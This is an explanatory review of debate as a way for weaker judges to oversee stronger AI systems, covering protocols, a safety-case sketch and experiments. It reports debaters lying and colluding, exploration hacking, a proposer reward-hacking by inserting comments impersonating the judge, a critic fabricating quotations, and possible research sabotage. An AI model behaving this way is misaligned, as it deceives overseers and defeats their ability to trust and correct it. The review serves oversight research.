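Real debaters have limited computation, and in 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater could exploit this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a large number x that is the product of two randomly chosen primes. A standard test quickly shows that x isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors.

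Suppose Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor of x. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without factoring x. He picks an interval at random, and Alice divides it into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. Bob's chance of still having a factor in his interval falls roughly tenfold with each round.

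Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, and she doesn't need to. This is an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can find it. Under the usual rules, Bob loses if he can't identify the flaw, so lying is easier here than refuting the lie. Obfuscated arguments also emerged on their own in earlier experiments.

### Protocols for debaters with limited computation

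Doubly-efficient debate, a 2024 proposal by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, avoids obfuscation by making the debaters write out the complete argument in a form that people could check. An honest debater with limited computation can then always win, and the judge needs to check only one step. But the complete argument can be very long. If each claim depends on ten subclaims, the fifth level down has 100,000 of them. A model defending a large change to a program would have to document how every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

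Prover-estimator debate keeps the step-by-step narrowing but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. He only has to give reasonable probabilities. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator, and a round works like this:

1. Bob has already given a probability p that the current claim is true. Alice states whether p is too low (a = 1), too high (a = −1) or about right (a = 0).
2. Alice divides the claim into subclaims.
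3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A program draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether it would make the claim true (v = 1) or false (v = 0).
5. Alice receives a(v − p), multiplied by a weight that grows each round. Bob loses the same amount.
6. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round, and Bob's probability for that subclaim becomes the new p.

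In the last round, a human judgment replaces v.

Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then consistently assigns a probability of 0 to the whole claim and 0.9 to each subclaim. Alice can't find the false subclaim either, so she will probably choose a true one, for which Bob's estimate is only 0.1 too low. If she does the same in the next round, his error is at most about 0.01. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she gets almost no reward for the argument.

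Bob can also use this tactic against an honest Alice. If all ten subclaims are true, he can still insist that one is false, and each of his estimates will be only 0.1 too low even though he is completely wrong about the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the subclaims' probabilities can change the conclusion with a probability of at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten subclaims to be true has ρ = 10. If the claim is instead that a majority of studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ = 4.

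Their main theorem has two parts. If Alice knows a ρ-stable way to divide the claim and can answer every subclaim correctly, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, where d is the number of levels. And for every strategy Alice might use, honest or not, some Bob can limit her average reward to

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

Here η is a small error that Bob can reduce with more computation. The computation he needs also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the protocol suits only claims that divide into a few parts at a time.

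The theorem leads to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other makes the best reply to it. If Alice commits first and can almost always find a stable argument and answer its subclaims, she answers nearly all questions correctly at every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium. Three of the later authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

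The proof that a suitable Bob exists closely resembles GAN training. It starts with equal probabilities for all the combinations. Whenever a test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish Bob's probabilities from the true answers, a gradient step corrects the probabilities, and this continues until no such test remains. Nobody could run this procedure, because every correction requires the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a fairly small Bob exists, but not that training would find him.

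The stability requirement also excludes some correct arguments. A long mathematical proof depends on every step, so an honest Alice may lose when she relies on one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and they suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical subclaims.

Li and colleagues simplified the approach in 2026. In their protocol, Alice divides the claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. Bob then calculates how sensitive her argument is to errors, using a quantity equivalent to ρ. If this sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues from there until it reaches a subclaim that a person can judge.

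Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and that the assumption is justified if a majority do. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and have about a one-in-four chance of exposing her, without knowing which claims are false. If Alice claims only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim would overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as one in 50. He can therefore reject her argument as too sensitive.

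Li and colleagues prove that if Alice's original answer is wrong, she has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of losing each debate, whatever she does. If ρ = 4 and each claim splits into 99 subclaims at each of three levels (d = 3), that chance is at least one in 64, so about 190 debates are enough to catch her with 95 per cent probability. Checking every subclaim at the bottom level would take 970,299 human judgments. An honest Alice always wins if she can find a suitable argument and answer its subclaims.

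These guarantees apply to every question, whereas those of prover-estimator debate hold only on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other player does. Li and colleagues also prove that the protocol is close to the best possible for each problem. With three levels and a sensitivity of 4 at every step, any method that is right at least 95 per cent of the time needs at least 58 human judgments. The proof assumes that the method can only ask for judgments and cannot use any knowledge of how people reach them.

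All these theorems define human judgment of the simplest subclaims as correct. They show how to extend that judgment to harder questions, but if people are consistently wrong about the simplest subclaims, a debate can reach the wrong answer even with perfect play.

### Which lessons from GANs carry over

Arora and colleagues' theorem on limited discriminators concerns missing variety across many images, so it doesn't transfer directly to debate. A debate judge assesses a single answer, and an opponent who knows more than the judge decides what to examine. But in debate, as in a GAN, a flaw affects training only if it changes the judge's verdict. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. They argue that debate needs judges above some threshold of ability, but don't know whether people meet it.

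A judge who sees only one branch of an argument can also miss inconsistencies between branches. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a term that means different things in different subclaims. Each step may look right even though the whole argument is invalid, and prover-estimator debate has no safeguard against this.

Imbalance between the players can harm both GANs and debate, but in different ways. A discriminator that becomes too strong gives the generator almost no gradient, so learning stalls. A debater that becomes too strong can tell lies that its opponent can't refute, so training rewards the lies. Using the same network for both sides of a debate keeps their abilities equal, which an image GAN can't do because its networks have different jobs. The order of speaking may still favour one side, and Irving and colleagues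 suggest simultaneous statements or a second debate with the order reversed. Equal ability doesn't prevent obfuscated arguments, because Alice can win with an argument that neither side understands. Learning can also stall in a debate. If Bob finds a flaw in only one of 100,000 debates, almost all of them give Alice the same reward for lying as for telling the truth.

Debate can cycle in almost the same way as GAN training, because both agents keep adapting to each other. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both agents learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again. They note that self-play has worked well in Go, but they know of no theory that explains why it should converge. A GAN's developers can tolerate cycling because they can measure image quality with the FID and keep the best version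 of the generator, but debate has no comparable measure of honesty on questions that people can't answer.

Li and colleagues argue that training is much more stable when honesty is a dominant strategy. That removes one cause of cycling, because the best strategy no longer depends on the opponent. But in their protocol an honest Alice wins whatever Bob does, so once she is honest, Bob gets no reward for keeping his skills. If Bob is a trained model, he could still forget how to choose subclaims properly. A fixed program that did the calculation for him would avoid this.

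A debater needs only one correct answer to each question and one good argument for it, so incomplete coverage is harmless in that respect, whereas a generator that never draws people has failed to reproduce its data. But the debating agents may never try some of the strongest arguments. The theorems assume that Bob will make the best available reply, so a false answer may survive because he never learned the objection that would defeat it. The average-case guarantee of prover-estimator debate also allows a small share of wrong answers, which could all be in the same subject. Agents can also leave things out by refusing to answer. Irving and colleagues would let agents win by showing that a question is too hard, but warn that debate would become useless if this argument always succeeded.

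CycleGAN's two generators learned to hide information in their maps because they shared a reward. Two debaters in a zero-sum game have no such reason to cooperate, because whatever helps one hurts the other. Debate can easily lose this advantage. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both seem honest, but rejected the idea because the agents could then collude on consistent lies. Opposed rewards also don't prevent collusion between agents with goals outside the game, or attacks on the software that would let both agents win. Buhl and colleagues warn that the model standing in for the human judge might also deliberately misreport what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the system in training.

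### What a safety case would still have to assume

Engineers write a safety case to show, with reasons and evidence, that a particular use of a system carries an acceptably low risk. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in which it does one to two weeks of human work. It then sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. Training uses prover-estimator debate. The developers would have to establish four claims:

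1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low after deployment.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

GAN research bears most directly on the claim that training has reached a global equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues expect a proof to show that suitable debaters exist, and would take diminishing returns from further training as a sign that training has settled. But it might have settled at a local equilibrium, and they acknowledge that their evidence against this is weak. Equilibria are quick to compute in games small enough to write out as a table, but debate between language models is too large for that.

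Buhl and colleagues consider exploration hacking the main danger at this stage. A model does this when it deliberately avoids strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. Debaters might, for instance, withhold some counterarguments so that people never learn of them. The safety case needs a guarantee that this hasn't happened, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody knows how to provide one. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater, Alice, and keep training the other, Bob. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, she probably wasn't holding back.

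Farnia and Ozdaglar ran a similar test on six GANs, with the discriminator frozen, and all six failed although their images had been good. The failure mattered little in practice because people could see before the test that the images were good. In debate, the case for honesty depends on having reached an equilibrium, so a similar failure would remove its main support. Even passing the test would not be conclusive, since Bob might also be holding back, especially if the same model plays both parts.

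The claim about wrong answers requires stable arguments and reliable human judgments. Random mistakes by the judges should average out over training, but the agent would learn to exploit systematic ones. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgment to be among the hardest requirements to meet. They suggest testing judges on questions with known answers, but acknowledge that the results may not apply to questions whose answers are unknown. They also worry that some truths about research may be impossible to defend step by step. For example, an experienced researcher may recognise a promising plan without being able to prove that it is promising.

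To keep the error rate low after deployment, the developers would keep running debates about the agent's actions and retrain it on the results. This can correct mistakes only after they happen, so it is safe only where a few mistakes would not be disastrous. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error does as much harm as possible, and compare the expected number of errors with the number needed for sabotage. An agent that takes 2,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1 per cent makes two errors on average, so the setting is safe only if sabotage requires many more than two. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't coordinate its errors across separate runs.

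Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They expect the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not meet its low-stakes condition, although early systems doing alignment research under careful restrictions might. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers have mostly presented it as a way to justify a system after development.

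The protocol by Li and colleagues appeared the year after the sketch and would strengthen the sketch's claim about wrong answers, because the protocol's guarantee covers each question separately. The protocol still requires stable arguments and correct human judgments at the final step. It also doesn't provide the missing exploration guarantee, because a proof that honesty is the best strategy doesn't show that a trained model follows that strategy.

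## Oversight by opposed AI systems in experiments

Experiments can test whether trained models argue honestly, but most debate experiments don't train the debaters. Researchers prompt existing models to argue, show the transcript to a weaker judge, and count how often the judge is right. This measures how much debate helps a judge before anyone optimises against that judge. GANs and frozen reward models go wrong during optimisation, and a prompted debater has had no chance to learn what a particular judge will fall for. To test for that problem, researchers have to train the debaters, or at least select their arguments by the judge's verdicts.

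### Debates about a hidden text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to a question about a short story. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer. Debate's advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive.

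There are two reasons to discount this result. First, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) points out that the judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90 per cent of the time, so a less compliant judge would have made consultancy look better. Second, the judge could not read the story, so debaters could easily help by finding the right passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too.

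Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on reading comprehension, mathematics, programming, logic and questions with images in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Their reading comprehension results were similar to those of Khan and colleagues. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on the other tasks, where the debaters had no hidden text to quote, and debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the questions directly.

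### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which debate helps a judge that can see everything. In their debates, a proposer answers a question, and a critic reads the answer and decides whether to agree. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer also chooses and defends its own answer, but there is no critic. Neither condition forces a model to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, a requirement that put consultancy at a disadvantage in some earlier comparisons.

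The researchers used 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A program can check the answers to both, so the researchers could score every verdict.

Their measure was macro-F1, which penalises a judge that approves everything. For each kind of answer, correct and incorrect, F1 is

2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose the proposer is right on 60 questions out of 100. A judge that approves every answer is 60 per cent accurate, but its F1 is 0.75 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.375. A judge that approves 50 of the 60 correct answers and rejects 25 of the 40 incorrect ones is 75 per cent accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.73.

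The table gives the gain from debate over consultancy for five pairs of models. The last two columns come from a review of transcripts and show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the answer for itself.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Judge's own score on the task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
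| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains are indistinguishable from zero. The first depends partly on the wording of the instructions, and fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. Consultancy still did worse than debate on the programming problems when it was given a second independent consultant to match debate's extra computation.

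In the three pairings where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. False approvals fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while false rejections hardly changed. Reducing false approvals is more useful if the verdicts are to serve as rewards, because a false approval rewards a model for faulty reasoning. The rebuttals made no measurable difference. In 94 to 99 per cent of cases, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate.

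Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with two conditions. The critic must be better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the judge is without help, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held for the three successful pairings and failed for the other two. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying answers, and the smaller Qwen critic was better by only 0.7 points. Models were better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so this more obvious explanation doesn't account for the split.

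Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can support a hypothesis but are too few to establish a law. The puzzles were also much harder than the programming problems, so it is hard to separate the gap between critic and judge from general differences in capability.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026) added mathematics problems and reported gains on five of the eight combinations of models and tasks. In one of these, debate only avoided the harm done by consultancy's one-sided advocacy. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 on mathematics with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw the proposer's answer with no speeches.

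The June results also cast doubt on how much the judges were checking. On the programming problems, the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of positive cases it caught) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too, but Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judge was probably often accepting the critic's view without checking it. If so, the judge's accuracy depends on the critic being honest.

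A reader of the update objected that macro-F1 favours a judge whose verdicts are evenly divided, so a judge that guessed at random could score higher under debate just because it approved fewer answers. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with a measure that gives zero to any random judge, and the gains remained. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen models on code, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Opus. The reader also objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary, so the set-up is an assisted grader, not a debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted this. Their results therefore show the value of a second opinion, but provide little evidence about whether a judge can cope with a critic rewarded for winning.

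### People and weaker models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges of debates between two opponents assigned to fixed sides. The researchers chose 10 scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, and wrote 10 pairs of claims about each, with one true and one false claim in every pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, and each side had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers recruited 507 people across five experiments and collected more than 75,000 verdicts from language models.

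Each judge chose between the two claims before and after the debate. Carro and colleagues arranged the groups so that about half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic, which is why the starting scores are close to chance. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate (p = 0.028), but changed little after consultancy, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Since judges had only two claims to choose from, 57.6 per cent is only a little better than chance.

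When Carro and colleagues instead tested people on a related claim that the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. They say the benefit transfers, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 1.0). Combining several people's verdicts by weighted voting worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

Results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a decline that just missed statistical significance. Both models started out far more accurate than the people, so they had less room to improve and more room to decline. Larger panels of AI judges didn't help significantly. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, although diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

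In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how often a weaker model successfully oversees a stronger one in four games: debate, the hidden-role game Mafia, a contest to hide flaws in code, and war games. They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess, and used the results to estimate the success rate of nested oversight, in which each model supervises a somewhat stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate at a given Elo gap, but oversight succeeded less often in all four games as the supervised model grew stronger relative to its overseer.

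### Selecting arguments without training

Training debaters is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated it in 2026 by selecting among finished arguments. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, in about 52,500 calls. A weaker judge scored every combination. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer submitted the solution with the best judge's score out of 10, and if the critic also chose the most damaging of 10 critiques.

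One experiment tested oversight by a judge, with and without a critic, on 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Without a critic, selecting programming solutions by the judge's score raised the judge's approval but lowered the share that were correct, as happens when a reward model is over-optimised. Adding a critic removed this effect on programming and proofs. A round of rebuttals improved results further on programming and puzzles but made them worse on proofs.

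Selecting better critiques, however, did not detectably change the proposer's accuracy. An ordinary prompted critic did as well as an optimised one, which weakens the case that the contest itself produces the benefit. Arcadia Alignment treats the question as open because its estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger. Selection also can't reproduce all the effects of training, because it picks the best argument for one question at a time, whereas a trained model can learn a trick that works on the judge across questions.

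### The first trained debaters

In the oldest debate experiment, from 2018, Irving and colleagues trained a judge to recognise handwritten digits from only a few pixels, then kept it unchanged during the debates. Two debaters that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The debaters were search programs that planned ahead by simulating possible moves, so the experiment avoided the instability that can arise when opponents are trained against each other. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 59.4 per cent if the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent after a debate. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent. The honest debater therefore won most of the time, though in this game neither debater could fabricate evidence.

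Language models can make things up. Radhakrishnan trained some to debate in 2023, using questions about short stories, and found no significant rise in the judge's accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues had more success the following year. Their judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they first trained on people's verdicts in earlier debates and then froze. Their debater was a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters, but it could read the story and the judge could not. Training went as follows:

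1. Two copies of the model debate a question, each defending an assigned answer.
2. Whenever it is one chosen side's turn, the model writes two alternative speeches, and the debate continues separately from each.
3. The judge reads every finished version and states its confidence in the chosen side. A speech's reward r is the average confidence over all the versions that contain it.
4. The model learns to prefer the better of each pair of speeches, with a target probability of σ(7r₁ − 7r₂).
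5. The researchers generate new debates with the improved model, add them to the old ones, and train again from the same starting point.

In step 4, a speech that raises the judge's confidence by 0.1 more than the alternative gets a target of 0.67, and one that raises it by 0.5 more gets 0.97. The model therefore learns most from speeches that make the largest difference.

The model's win rate against its other versions rose from 31 to 67 per cent. On 433 new questions, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often with the fully trained debaters than with the initial ones. Training consultants to persuade the same judge did not produce a similar improvement. Neither kind of training used the correct answers as a reward.

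The trained debaters won by becoming more informative. They quoted 96 per cent more words than at the start, while the trained consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' skill also carried over to a different judge. The correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants were learning the quirks of one judge.

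Exposing the opponent's errors contributed little to the judge's accuracy. When Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge side-by-side speeches from two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments, the judge was right 75 per cent of the time, averaged over the stages of training, compared with 77 per cent for debate. The judge was also as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, as after two-turn debates. The side with the true answer usually won, but the researchers had assigned the sides, so a model trained this way learns to argue well for whichever answer it is given, including a false one half the time.

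### Training the judge as well

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained provers and a smaller verifier on grade-school mathematics, updating the verifier between rounds. As training continued, the honest prover became steadily more accurate and the verifier steadily harder to fool, without the cycling of an undamped GAN. Because the problems had known answers, the verifier's labels stayed correct throughout.

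A prover rewarded only for correct answers solves more problems, but its solutions are harder to follow. Training it to write solutions that a weak verifier can check keeps only part of that gain in accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues call this a tension between performance and legibility. They hoped that later methods would need few or no known answers, which is the case that matters for oversight.

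### Training against a frozen judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained debaters without giving them any known answers. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the rewards.) They trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both roles on competition mathematics. As proposer it solved the problem, and as critic it wrote a short critique of the solution. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed during training. It voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r.

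The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so the judge was supervising a stronger model for most of the run.

To detect reward hacking, Kenton and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the known answers, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

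Here TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers that it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 60 of the correct answers and 10 of the incorrect ones, which gives an MCC of 0.52. If the proposer then learns to sound more convincing, the judge might accept 68 correct answers and 25 incorrect ones. The proposer's reward rises from 0.70 to 0.93 although it solves no more problems, and the MCC falls to 0.25.

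When Kenton and colleagues trained the proposer without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising, but the MCC fell steadily and accuracy peaked and then declined. The proposer had learned to add comments to its solutions, written as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained these comments by the time training was 30 per cent complete. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

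With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The table gives peak accuracy on problems not used in training.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frozen judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Frozen judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the known answers. The comparison combines three runs without a critic and four with one, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the 2-point difference. They put more weight on accuracy not collapsing. Without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method they can safely leave running.

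### Keeping the critic under control

To get this stability, Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value and limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Without a word limit, the critiques kept getting longer, their length swayed the judge, and the critic won on almost every problem. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will hack the judge unless the designers restrict the critic.

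The critic's 150-word limit resembles a gradient penalty, which restrains a GAN's discriminator so that the generator can keep learning. But the discriminator's labels are correct, whereas the critic was winning by exploiting a judge that could not learn from its mistakes. The limit also prevents the critic from fully explaining some errors.

Kenton and colleagues also looked for cycling. Cycling can occur even when the win rate is steady, since both players may be changing strategies at the same pace. They therefore matched each version of the proposer with slightly earlier and later versions of the critic, and vice versa. The critic seemed to stop improving about 25 per cent of the way through training, and the proposer about 40 per cent. They found no clear sign of cycling after that.

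Over training, the proposer came to play mostly honestly, but the critic did not. The proposer stopped impersonating the judge, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because its reward depended on the judge rejecting the answer. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems.

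Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a critic that may lie, and compare it to a lawyer who argues a case whatever the facts. After training, developers would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. This defence is reasonable as long as false criticism doesn't mislead the judge too often. Kenton and colleagues report that in an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which used easier mathematics problems, the proposer's accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms. They note that the model in that experiment could already solve most of its problems before training, whereas their own model still had much to learn.

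The critic was more dishonest when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. Letting the proposer reply made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply. Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals did not help, but their critics had no incentive to make false claims.

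In another test, the researchers instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the usual level. They call this a mild test because a prompt is much easier to unlearn than a goal acquired in training.

### Whether the critic has to learn

Kenton and colleagues also tried frozen critics. In these preliminary runs, the results were no better than with no critic, and the team concluded that the critic must train alongside the proposer. This conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's finding that a prompted critic was enough.

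One possible explanation is that training, unlike selection, teaches general tricks. Kenton and colleagues found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more readily than mathematical skill did, perhaps because a judge has the same weaknesses whatever the question. With enough training, a proposer could learn a trick that also works on a frozen critic, which it can't do by only submitting the best of 10 solutions. Neither team has tested this directly, and the frozen-critic runs were too preliminary to settle it.

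The judge limits how much even a well-trained critic can help. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic on its own, with the known answers as labels. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, it learned reasonably well. When they rewarded it for persuading the frozen judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict.
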